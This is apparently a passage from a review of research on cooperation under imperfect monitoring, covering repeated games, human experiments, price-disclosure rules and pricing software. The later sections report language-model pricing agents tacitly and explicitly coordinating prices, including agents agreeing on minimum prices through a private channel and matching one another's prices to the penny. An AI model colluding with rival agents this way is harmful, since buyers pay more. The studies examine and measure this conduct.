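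The result also depends on the payoffs. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, rescaled to fit the formula, give a *T* of 2 and an *S* of −0.5, and the required discount factor is never below 1. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore unstable for these learners in the standard dilemma and in the two-output market, however patient they are. Barfuss and Meylahn's result is good evidence that randomness can help agents learn to cooperate when the temptation to defect is modest, but it doesn't show that noisy learners generally cooperate more.

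The agents that learned in batches needed around 100,000 rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, while those that updated after every round needed around a million. Too much exploration (an ε of 0.3) kept cooperation low, and too little slowed learning.

### When learners can't tell which game they are in

Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, studied a different kind of noise. In each round, two learners face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, with equal chances. In a stag hunt, a player does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect. Each learner gets a signal of which game it is in, and the signal is sometimes wrong.

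An invented example shows why this can help. Let the prisoner's dilemma have the usual payoffs. In the stag hunt, let mutual cooperation pay 5 each, mutual defection 1 each, and let a lone defector get 2 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting against a cooperator then gains 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and loses 3 in the stag hunt. Suppose the signal is wrong with probability ν. For a player who sees "prisoner's dilemma" and expects the other to cooperate, the average gain from defecting is

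$$2(1-\nu) - 3\nu = 2 - 5\nu,$$

which is negative once ν is above 0.4. Players with accurate signals would defect in the prisoner's dilemma and could cooperate in the stag hunt, for an average of 3. With signals this poor, they can cooperate in both games and average 4.

A little noise lowered the payoffs of Barfuss and Mann's learners, because they sometimes defected in a stag hunt that they mistook for a prisoner's dilemma. Above a critical level of noise, always cooperating, whatever the signal, became stable, and most of the loss turned into a gain. Some starting points still led to mutual defection.

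The benefit disappeared when only one learner had poor signals. That learner ended up cooperating in both games, while the informed one defected whenever it saw a prisoner's dilemma. In the invented example, a completely uninformed player would average 2.5 and an informed partner 5. Each player therefore has a reason to improve its own signal, even though both are worse off if both do so. Barfuss and Mann conclude that an outside authority may have to regulate the flow of information for the shared benefit to last.

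The noise here hides the rules of the game but not the other player's move, so it doesn't interfere with punishment. It works like the censored demand report in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, which stops firms from recognising the booms when cheating would be most profitable.

### Reputations in groups

In a group, a player also has to know *who* defected. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 120 people and 120 trained agents in a video game called Clean Up. Groups of five earn points by collecting apples from an orchard. The apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, but players collect no apples while they are away cleaning it. Players can also give up 4 points to take 40 away from someone else.

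In one condition, players could tell the members of their group apart and track each one's contribution, while in the other they were largely indistinguishable. Human groups and agents both cleaned more and earned more in total when players were identifiable. They also took turns at the river more often instead of dividing it into territories, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

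The human result is stronger evidence than the agent result that identifiability matters, because the researchers built a concern for reputation into the agents' reward. That reward falls by 2.4 to 3.0 for each unit an agent's contribution is below the group average, and by only 0.16 to 0.20 for each unit above it. The agent result therefore shows what happens if players care about their reputation, including turn-taking that nobody programmed, but not that ordinary learning agents would come to care about it. Among the people, identifiability may also have made it easier to punish the right person, so reputation may not explain the whole effect.

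Larger groups can rely on indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation and earn one themselves by helping. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight rules for judging others, known as the leading eight, that can sustain this cooperation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that their analysis assumes public reputations, as if a central authority judged each act and everyone adopted its verdict.

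When judgments are private, a single misreading can spread. Suppose Ann wrongly believes that Bob refused to help someone, so she refuses to help Bob and considers this justified. Everyone else still thinks well of Bob, so they now think badly of Ann and may refuse to help her. Anyone who shares Ann's view of Bob will also disagree with the others about Ann. Simulations with private, noisy and incomplete information suggest that the leading eight lose their ability to sustain cooperation as such disagreements multiply. Contrite tit-for-tat fails after a perception error for the same reason, but with fewer people involved.

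Incomplete information is less harmful than these disagreements. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, reputations can take any value on a scale instead of being only good or bad. Missing some interactions mainly changes how fast the group settles, not where it ends up. The leading eight norms recover from a single disagreement at different speeds. Cooperation is harder to sustain if people barely revise their opinions after seeing what others do, or barely let those opinions affect whom they help.

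### Language models and a 10% error rate

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into computer programs. They asked for complete strategies because earlier work had found that language models choosing one move at a time often missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles.

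The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. In the noisy version, each move had a 10% chance of being the opposite of what the strategy chose. The evolutionary simulation used a population of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. After all the players had played each other, those with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced a player picked at random. This continued until only one attitude was left.

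Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the design with four newer models and 500 evolutionary runs per condition. When the population starts with four players of each attitude, each attitude would win a third of runs by chance. Averaged over the three prompts, the shares of runs that ended with only cooperative or only aggressive players were:

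| Model | Cooperative, no errors | Cooperative, 10% errors | Aggressive, no errors | Aggressive, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 39% | 10% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 33% | 16% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 34% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 41% | 6% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Willis and colleagues) | 47% | 35% | 11% | 23% |
| ChatGPT-4o (Willis and colleagues) | 46% | 40% | 15% | 22% |

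Errors moved the results towards what chance alone would produce, including in populations that started with eight aggressive players out of 12, where aggressive strategies would win 67% of runs by chance. For the four newer models, aggressive strategies won an average of 42% of these runs without errors and 65% with them. Errors thus seem to have removed most of the advantage of cooperative strategies without giving aggressive ones much of an advantage.

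Tit-for-tat is a likely reason. Willis and colleagues noticed that their models' cooperative and neutral strategies mostly cooperated first and then broadly followed tit-for-tat. Against itself, tit-for-tat earns almost 3 points a round without errors but only 2.25 with them. If the newer models wrote similar strategies, errors would have removed their advantage in the same way.

It isn't clear that newer models cope better with errors. With errors, the cooperative share fell by about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Zúñiga Bolívar found no statistically significant difference between the two drops. The share fell by 15 points for GPT-5.4 Mini, compared with 6 for the older ChatGPT-4o.

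Prompt wording can affect the outcome as much as errors do. Without errors, aggressive strategies won 2% of balanced runs when Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a direct description of the game, and 24% when the same dilemma was presented as a real-world story. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes testing for this by varying the agent's persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of the move history while keeping the game fixed.

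A prompt can also change how a model interprets a defection. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, GPT-4 started to cooperate again after a defection when researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. The same information makes people more forgiving. A developer may therefore be able to make a model more generous by adding a single sentence to its prompt.

### What changes when the players are sellers

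Tit-for-tat has the same problem in markets, where firms that match each other's price cuts too strictly can get stuck in a price war that neither wants. The fixes work less well there. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player makes the error. But when weak demand lowers the market price, both firms get the same false sign that the other has defected, as if each had misread the other in the same round. Contrition doesn't help because neither firm has done anything to make up for.

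Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from a shared false alarm. Both firms start a price war, see that they have made the same move and return to collusion after one period. But one period of war is too short to deter cheating in the two-output market, because a firm gains 1,250 immediately and the 1,250 it loses a period later is discounted. With perfect monitoring and a discount factor of 0.95, two periods would be enough. Noisy signals require longer wars, as in Green and Porter's model.

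Generosity is riskier for sellers than for players with only two moves. When players have only two moves, a rule that forgives a third of defections is safe because every defection is equally large and visible. Sellers can also cheat by small amounts, and a cartel that tolerates slightly low prices encourages them to do so.

The findings on identifiability carry over well from games to cartels. Clean Up's players contributed more when others could see who was contributing, and the lysine cartel held together better once its members could see one another's sales. The difficulty of sustaining cooperation with private reputations also matches the finding that firms collude more easily when they all see the same signal.

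The evolutionary results are the hardest to apply to firms. In those simulations, a strategy spreads by outscoring others in the same population, whereas a firm chooses its own software and cares about its profit rather than its rank. Errors weakened cooperative strategies that language models had written in advance, but a firm that noticed its software entering needless price wars could tell the model that some low prices are accidents.

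## What human experiments and real markets show

When people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money and errors sometimes change their moves, few use tit-for-tat. Those who cooperate mostly excuse their partner's first defection and retaliate only if the defections continue.

### Excusing the first defection

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, recruited 384 people at Harvard. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. The computer reversed each move with a fixed probability of up to 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so a player who saw a defection didn't know whether it was deliberate.

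The researchers varied the error rate in the sessions with a benefit of 8. In the last four games of each session, they found:

| Chance of an error | Cooperation in all rounds | Still cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People cooperated about as often at the lower error rate as they did without errors, probably because they excused most first defections, but they cooperated less at the higher rate. With a benefit of 3 and an error rate of 1/8, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time, compared with 49–61% at the larger benefits.

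Excusing a first defection makes sense here. With a benefit of 8 and an error rate of 1/8, an estimated 23% of players always tried to defect. Suppose everyone else tries to cooperate until someone defects. If a partner defects in the first round, the chance that it was a mistake is only about one in three, but it is over 99% if the partner cooperated for three rounds before defecting.

The most common cooperative strategy in those sessions was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the partner defects twice in a row. After a single mistake, two such players lose a combined 6 points and go on cooperating, while two tit-for-tat players lose that much every round until another error interrupts the cycle of retaliation.

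A partner can exploit a tit-for-two-tats player's tolerance by defecting every other round. If there are no further errors, this never provokes retaliation, and the partner averages 7 points instead of 6. Fudenberg and colleagues confirmed by simulation that tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium at any benefit level they tested, but they found no significant number of people using the alternating strategy. They also found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, even with a benefit of 8, where it is an equilibrium. That strategy resumes cooperation just after both players have defected, which they had expected most people to find strange.

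FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, and it succeeded.

### A noisy signal that both players see

A player in that experiment always knew which move the partner had made, but not which one the partner had intended. A market price gives less information, because it doesn't show who overproduced. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) recreated this situation with 240 students. In the noisy sessions, both players saw the same number after each round, which tended to be higher if they had cooperated. Games continued to another round with probability 0.9.

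The table gives average payoffs as a profit gain, with mutual defection as 0% and mutual cooperation as 100%. The middle column shows the most players could earn in a symmetric equilibrium based on the public signal.

| Noise in the signal | Highest equilibrium payoff | Payoff observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% |
| Low | 95% | 77% |
| Medium | 49% | 70% |
| High | 0 | 47% |
| No signal at all | 0 | 27% |
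| No noise, but a new partner every round | 0 | 42% |

Payoffs fell as noise increased, but much more gradually than the theory predicts. They were below the theoretical maximum when the signal was good and above it when the signal was poor. Some of this cooperation didn't depend on the threat of punishment, since people who changed partners every round still achieved 42%. Repeated partners achieved 43 points more than that with perfect monitoring and 28 points more with medium noise, but with high noise there was no statistically significant improvement.

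Average payoffs in players' first game were almost identical across conditions. With experience, players cooperated more where theory allows cooperation and less where it doesn't.

In the treatments with low and medium noise, the strategy that best fitted people's choices was to cooperate if the latest signal was above a single threshold and defect if it was below. This strategy has no fixed punishment period, unlike Green and Porter's price wars, and resembles the rules that Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners found using only the last price.

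In a laboratory experiment, *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had people repeatedly choose outputs in a market with noisy prices, and varied how long they had to wait before changing output. Quick reactions help players collude under perfect monitoring, but that advantage disappeared here, which is consistent with Sannikov and Skrzypacz's argument about fast-moving firms.

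### Similar cooperation, different strategies

In theory, private signals make cooperation harder still. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect, public and private monitoring in games with the same average payoffs. Under perfect monitoring, players saw their partner's actual move. Under public and private monitoring, they saw a signal of it that was wrong 10% of the time. Players under public monitoring also saw the signal their partner received.

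The 2015 working paper by Aoyagi and colleagues gives these results for 206 players:

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds (last four games) | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players made the same move | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Cooperated again after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperated after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
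| Estimated share of players with lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Cooperation was no lower with private signals than with perfect monitoring, and it was higher with public signals, by a statistically significant margin. This may be because a player who sees both signals can tell when the partner has received a false one, and can excuse the retaliation that follows. But in Aoyagi and Fréchette's earlier experiment, even a little noise reduced payoffs, so these results don't show that public noise generally helps.

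People's strategies changed more across monitoring conditions than their rate of cooperation did. Under perfect monitoring, the most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-tat and a grim strategy that never forgives, both of which punish the first defection. Under public monitoring, many players always cooperated or punished only after two bad signals in a row. Under private monitoring, the leading cooperative strategy used a running score. The score starts at 0, rises by one after a good signal and falls by one after a bad one, but stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates as long as the score isn't negative. After a run of good signals, the player defects only after three bad ones in a row.

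This strategy pools evidence, much as Stigler's sellers could compare sales across many customers. It also fits the theory of private monitoring better than immediate retaliation does.

The estimated strategy shares are imprecise, and the gap between 33% and 51% could be due to chance. The direct evidence is stronger. Among players who had always cooperated, significantly fewer kept cooperating after their first bad signal under perfect monitoring than in either noisy treatment.

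All of these players stayed with one partner for a whole game. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009) in which people changed partners within a small group every round and saw only their own partner's move. Cooperation broke down even in groups small enough that cooperating was possible in theory.

### Copying the most profitable rival

Some experiments support Stigler's view that sellers collude more easily when they have better information about one another. But in the four-firm experiments reported in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1999), sellers produced more when they could see each rival's output and profit, which suggests they colluded less.

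Their sellers chose outputs for 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Total output is 49.5 under full collusion, 79.2 at the competitive benchmark and 99 when the price equals cost. The 1997 working paper by Huck and colleagues gives these averages for total output over the last 20 periods:

| What sellers knew about demand and costs | Could not see individual rivals | Saw each rival's output and profit |
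|---|---|---|
| Everything | 82.6 | 91.6 |
| Only general facts, such as that higher output lowers the price | – | 96.4 |
| Nothing | 93.6 | 138.9 |

In the first row, letting sellers see individual rivals lowered the average price from about 17 to about 8. The 138.9 in the last row probably reflects confusion, since those sellers lost money in almost every period. More information about the market itself, by contrast, reduced output.

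Vega-Redondo (1997) had given a reason to expect this. Suppose that firms copy whichever firm earned the most last period and occasionally try something different by mistake. In the two-firm market with demand of 300 and no costs, let both firms start at the collusive output of 75:

| Outputs | Price | Profits | What the firms copy next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 and 75 | 150 | 11,250 and 11,250 | – |
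| 100 and 75 | 125 | 12,500 and 9,375 | 100 |
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 10,000 and 10,000 | – |
| 120 and 100 | 80 | 9,600 and 8,000 | 120 |
| 120 and 120 | 60 | 7,200 and 7,200 | – |

The firm that raises its output from 100 to 120 lowers its own profit by 400 and its rival's by 2,000. It now earns more than its rival, so the rival copies it. As long as the price is above cost, the firm with the larger output earns more, so copying pushes output up until each firm produces 150 and the price is zero. If one firm then cuts its output to 140, the price rises to 10 and that firm earns 1,400, but its rival earns 1,500, so nobody copies the cut. A firm that copies the leader is in effect trying to earn more than its rivals rather than as much as it can.

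Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, repeated the comparison with four sellers of similar but not identical products. Every seller knew the demand function and saw its rivals' average choice, and some also saw each rival's choice and profit. When sellers chose outputs, this extra information raised average output from 74.7 to 83.4 and lowered the price by about a third, from 76 to 52. When they chose prices, the price fell only from 45 to 41, a difference that could be due to chance. In that version, the competitive benchmark is close to the outcome that copying would produce, so the extra information could have little effect.

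These results don't refute the theory of punishment, because demand didn't fluctuate and even the sellers with less information could detect a deviation from the average. The extra data showed sellers who was earning the most, which helped them decide whom to copy, but it did much less to help them notice cheating. The results do show that people may use information about rivals in ways that hurt their own profits.

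The effect may also be temporary. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2015), Daniel Friedman, Steffen Huck and colleagues extended a similar game to 1,200 periods. Players didn't know the demand function but saw everyone's output and profit. Output rose to highly competitive levels within 50 periods, about when earlier experiments had stopped. After 100 periods it began to fall, eventually dropping deep into the collusive range. The players gradually stopped copying the most profitable firm and started matching their rivals' output, so when one firm raised its output, the others soon did too.

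The 40-period experiments may therefore have captured only the first stage of learning. Every player in the long game could see its rivals, so that game doesn't establish that visibility caused the later collusion. But early competition in a transparent market is weak evidence that the market will stay competitive.

### A railroad cartel

In real markets, researchers often don't know which signals firms respond to, or what would have happened without cheating. Most empirical work on price wars under imperfect monitoring has used records of the Joint Executive Committee, an American railroad cartel of the 1880s. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette's review, early studies estimated that the cartel's behaviour was close to the competitive benchmark even in its collusive periods, while Ellison (1994) estimated that it was much closer to monopoly.

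Ellison found several events that made a price war significantly more likely, as Green and Porter's theory requires. However, the estimated threat of a price war was too weak to deter cheating, and some railroads appear to have cut prices secretly, unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model. The cartel's history therefore gives more support to their claim that firms respond to bad signals than to their claim that this response deters cheating.

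### Who learns from published prices?

Governments have sometimes ordered sellers to publish their prices, which gives researchers a cleaner test of how information affects pricing. Published prices can inform buyers, sellers or both, and informing buyers and informing sellers have opposite effects on the incentive to cut prices.

Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €100. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and only a tenth of its rival's customers notice and switch, it sells 1,100 litres and earns €88, less than before. If half of them switch, it sells 1,500 litres and earns €120. Telling buyers about prices can therefore make a price cut profitable.

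Once the rival matches the cut, each station is back to selling 1,000 litres and earns €80. If the rival takes a week to notice, the first station gains €140 in that week. If the rival sees every price immediately and responds within minutes, the first station gains almost nothing before its profit falls. Showing sellers each other's prices can therefore remove the reason to cut prices.

**Danish concrete** is the clearest case of information helping sellers. To increase transparency, Denmark's competition authority began in October 1993 to publish the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete. These prices included previously confidential discounts of the kind Stigler described. As Huck and colleagues report, Albæk and co-authors (1997) found that prices then rose by 15–20%. The comparison is before-and-after, with no untreated market as a control, although Albæk and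 co-authors considered rising demand and capacity limits as explanations and rejected them.

A study of **Chilean petrol** had a more convincing comparison group. In 2012, the government phased in a website that listed station prices, so researchers could compare stations already on the website with stations that had not yet joined. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) found that disclosure raised margins by 9% on average. The increase was larger where consumers searched less, because there the information mainly reached competitors.

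German petrol stations have had to report every price change since 2013, and apps pass the prices on to drivers almost immediately. Montag and Winter (2020), in *Price Transparency Against Market Power*, compared German stations with French ones and found that margins fell by 13%. German chains had already been monitoring their local rivals, so the rule probably gave drivers more new information than it gave sellers. The finding is not settled, because Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth (2017) compared Germany with other European countries and found that prices rose. When a rule applies to a whole country at once, the estimated effect depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

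**Israeli supermarkets** had to post their prices online from 2015. In *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, Ater and Rigbi (2023) used several comparison groups, including products whose prices were already easy to compare, and found that prices fell by 4–5% and became more similar across stores. Much of the information seems to have reached shoppers through news reports and cheaper chains' advertisements, so a disclosure rule can work even if few people look up prices themselves.

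Large **Australian petrol** chains subscribed to a service that gave them one another's prices many times a day. The competition authority took them to court, and under the settlement one chain lost access while its rivals continued to share data. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, by Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, found that margins then rose.

The researchers think this happened because a chain that can't follow its rivals' prices closely can't respond to each cut, so its rivals can count on it to keep its own price high. If they're right, shared data does more than help firms detect price cuts. In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, prices also rose when only one seller could predict the other's next price. The Australian case doesn't show what would have happened if every chain had lost access, but it suggests that a remedy that removes information from only one firm can backfire.

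The petrol and supermarket results appear to fit the distinction between buyers and sellers, but the studies rarely measure directly what each group learned. The effect sizes also aren't all comparable, because a 9% increase in a petrol station's margin affects drivers much less than a 9% increase in the price of petrol.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Germany's reporting rule also created detailed price records, which *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used to study pricing software that became widely available to the country's petrol stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers looked for sudden, lasting changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They classified a station as an adopter when several of these measures changed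 at about the same time.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its local market is already changing. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software elsewhere. A decision at headquarters to equip hundreds of stations is unlikely to depend on conditions near any one of them. This method would still mislead if brands made other changes at the same time that also raised margins.

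In the 2020 working-paper version, adoption raised average margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted. When both did, margins rose by 28%, or a little over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre.

If the software raised margins by estimating demand better or adjusting prices to the time of day, it should also have raised them at stations without competitors. It had no effect there or in markets with a single adopter, which suggests that margins rose because of how the two stations' pricing interacted.

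The study can't show what that interaction was. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, which Assad and colleagues take as a sign that the algorithms gradually learned to collude tacitly. But even a station that changed its price 20 times a day would make only about 7,300 changes a year, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands of periods. If the stations' software learned to punish price cuts, it must have learned from far fewer price changes than those agents needed, or had some training beforehand.

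Other mechanisms would also require both stations to adopt the software. Two programs might change prices at similar times, as Hansen and colleagues' bandits did, and so underestimate how sensitive drivers are to price. They might also follow a fixed rule of matching any price cut immediately, which would remove the gain from cutting even if the programs learned nothing. Managers might have taken a year to find the most profitable settings. The researchers observed prices but not the software's code, its inputs or the instructions station owners gave it.

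The evidence is also limited to a market where monitoring is almost perfect. By law, each station's software can obtain its rivals' prices within minutes, so a rival's price cut is visible and unlikely to be confused with weak demand. To distinguish punishment from the other explanations, researchers would need to see how the software responds when a rival unexpectedly lowers its price, and whether margins fall when the software no longer receives that rival's prices.

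## Language-model agents with different views of the market

Researchers can hide a rival's prices from a prompted language-model agent and see whether margins fall, which Assad and colleagues could not do with petrol stations' pricing software. The agent's only information about its market's past is the text in its prompt. In each period, the researchers' program sends the model its instructions, a table of past prices and sales, and any notes the model wrote earlier, and the model returns a price. To hide a rival's prices, the researchers only have to leave out a column of the table.

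Unlike a Q-table, the model doesn't change during the game. It adapts because each prompt contains a longer history, and it has already learned about competition, customers and price wars from its training text. Fish and colleagues argue that such agents avoid two obstacles that made firms unlikely to adopt earlier learning algorithms: long, costly training, and strategies that competitors could easily exploit.

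### High prices without training

Fish and colleagues compared two instruction texts that differ only in the last few lines of their opening paragraph. One repeats that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while the other mentions that a lower price can increase sales. Under both texts, two agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Under the first text, their profits came close to those of a monopolist that owned both firms. In the August 2026 version of the study, agents using a newer model, GPT-5.2, also charged high prices.

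After a rival set a low price, the agents tended to set low prices for several periods, with the response fading over time. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners responded similarly. The response was steeper under the instructions that produced higher prices, as we would expect if the threat of retaliation supports those prices. But this evidence comes from a regression on the agents' ordinary price movements, so it is weaker than evidence from forcing one agent to cut its price and observing the other's response.

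High prices also survived when Fish and colleagues made demand random. Each agent still saw every price, so random demand couldn't disguise a price cut, and the result doesn't show that language models have solved Green and Porter's problem. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners also lost little to demand shocks when they could see each other's outputs.

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents a theoretical model of sellers that use language models to set prices. In the model, chance fluctuations can tip a market towards competition. Larger batches average out these fluctuations, which makes collusion more likely.

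Agents that can see each other's prices may be able to coordinate without communicating directly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games among three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic did not test what happens without the board. It also gives no price levels, so its account shows that the agents coordinated but not how much buyers overpaid.

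### When only one seller sees the other's prices

Keppo and colleagues varied what the agents could see. They used the market from Calvano and colleagues' first pricing study, where each product costs 1 to make and buyers choose partly at random but favour the better offer. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint monopoly price is 1.92. Each seller was a copy of a fairly small open model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Each seller's prompt contained its cost, discount factor, last plan and up to 100 rounds of its own prices, sales and profits. The prompt also listed the rival's past prices, unless the researchers had hidden them.

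Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, so the experiment doesn't show how long high prices would last after that.

When both sellers saw each other's prices, they charged 22% more than the competitive price on average. When only one did, they charged 7% more. The table converts the results to profit gains, using the study's demand formula and assuming that every seller charges the average price:

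| Sellers | Average final price | Competitive price | Approximate profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient, both see rival's prices | 1.80 | 1.47 | 91% |
| Two patient, only one sees rival's prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 36% |
| One patient, one that values only current profit | 1.62 | 1.47 | 49% |
| Two that value only current profit | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient, one a smaller model | 1.78 | 1.47 | 87% |
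| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 | 100% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Five patient (prices never settled) | 1.51 | 1.31 | 36% |

A typical run with unequal access shows how the price fell. The seller that could not see its rival's prices soon settled at 1.60. The informed seller tried 1.65, got no response, and later cut its price to 1.55. This was close to the most profitable price against a rival that always charges 1.60, which is about 1.53. The informed seller earned about 24% more than the competitive profit, and the uninformed seller earned about 11% more.

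This fits the theory of detection, in which a seller's temptation to cheat depends on what its rival can see. The informed seller risked little by undercutting its rival. But the uninformed seller could have earned about 3% more by lowering its price to 1.51, so prices stayed as high as they did at least partly because it failed to find a more profitable price. This looks more like a seemingly collusive outcome than collusion sustained by the threat of punishment.

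The main experiment tests unequal access but has no condition in which neither seller sees the other's prices, so it can't show whether prices fell because information was missing or because one seller had an advantage over the other. Keppo and colleagues take the result as support for limiting data sharing between competitors, but such a limit would normally apply to every firm. Unequal access also doesn't always lower prices. Margins rose when one Australian petrol chain lost access to its rivals' price data.

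The study also reports a check with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Prices were 57% above the competitive level when both sellers saw each other's prices and 42% above it when only one did. Buyers again paid less under unequal access, but both average prices, 2.31 and 2.09, were above the monopoly price. Two sellers charging 2.31 would have a profit gain of only about 14%, compared with 83% at 2.09. Unequal access probably helped the sellers in this test by keeping their prices closer to the monopoly price.

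The reported effect of adding sellers needs a similar correction. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with a competitive price of 1.47, which puts four sellers 11% above the competitive level and five sellers 3% above it. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added, and Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculates it as 1.33 for four sellers in this market. Measured against the competitive price for their own number of sellers, four sellers charged about 23% above it and five about 15%. Adding sellers did make collusion harder, but by less than the published percentages suggest. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for their market, perhaps because it is a round number.

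### When neither seller sees the other

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, add the missing condition. They started with two agents set up like those of Fish and colleagues, in the same two-seller market, then changed one feature at a time and ran each version five times. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

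With full price histories, the agents charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price from both agents roughly halved the index, as did replacing the period-by-period history with a summary of how each price had performed. Doing both lowered prices further. The index fell to 0.13 when the agents also chose a probability for each price instead of a single price, and revised their choices only every 50 periods. Choosing probabilities had no such effect by itself, and neither did a shorter raw history.

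Hiding prices therefore makes a substantial difference, but halving the price index cuts the profit gain by less than half. At an index of 0.5, the price is about 1.70 and sellers still get around 70% of the profit gain from collusion. Individual runs varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

These agents could still detect a rival's price cut from their own sales, because demand in this market has no random component. If both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts its price to 1.60, the other loses a third of its sales. Since that seller's own price hasn't changed, only a price cut by its rival can explain the loss. The uninformed seller in Keppo and colleagues' experiment could make the same inference. Stigler's sellers had a harder task because their customers also left for other reasons. A full test of imperfect monitoring would hide prices and make demand random, and neither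 study does both.

Bichler and colleagues warn that hiding prices has no simple effect when the agents differ. In one market, two firms sold an identical product that cost 0.10, and buyers would pay at most 0.36. One agent read the full price history, while the other received only a summary and set probabilities. When each agent saw the other's prices, the market price settled close to the maximum. The second agent undercut the first by one price step in about a third of the last 100 periods and took 66% of the profit. When the researchers hid the first agent's prices from the second, prices moved in repeated cycles. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second usually stayed below it and earned 71% of the profit. The average price was 0.26, lower than before but still far above cost.

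Prices followed the same pattern in a second pairing, averaging 0.28 when visible and 0.25 when hidden. The effect on profits was less predictable, because hiding prices changed which agent earned more. Each of these results comes from a single run. None of them shows hidden prices making a pair of sellers charge more, but they do show that an agent can learn from its own sales that a high price is safe.

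### Language models against other algorithms

Real sellers are unlikely to use identical software. In some pairings, prices rise very quickly because a language model can read the price history. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple rule that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after a period without sales. From the third period, the model charged the same price as the rule. Since the two split the sales, the rule kept raising its price, and both reached the maximum price in period 21.

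Other opponents did better against the language model. Coin betting, a learning algorithm with counterfactual feedback, priced one or two steps below the model and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the model stopped charging its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Language-model sellers are therefore less safe from exploitation than Fish and colleagues suggest, at least against a rival of this kind.

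A language model can also be profitable without raising prices. A version that received only its own results and revised its probabilities every 25 periods earned 71–72% of the profit against each of four standard learning algorithms. It found profitable prices faster than they did and usually undercut them. When two copies competed with each other, they drove prices down almost to cost. A firm could therefore have good reason to adopt a pricing agent that keeps prices low until its competitors change their software.

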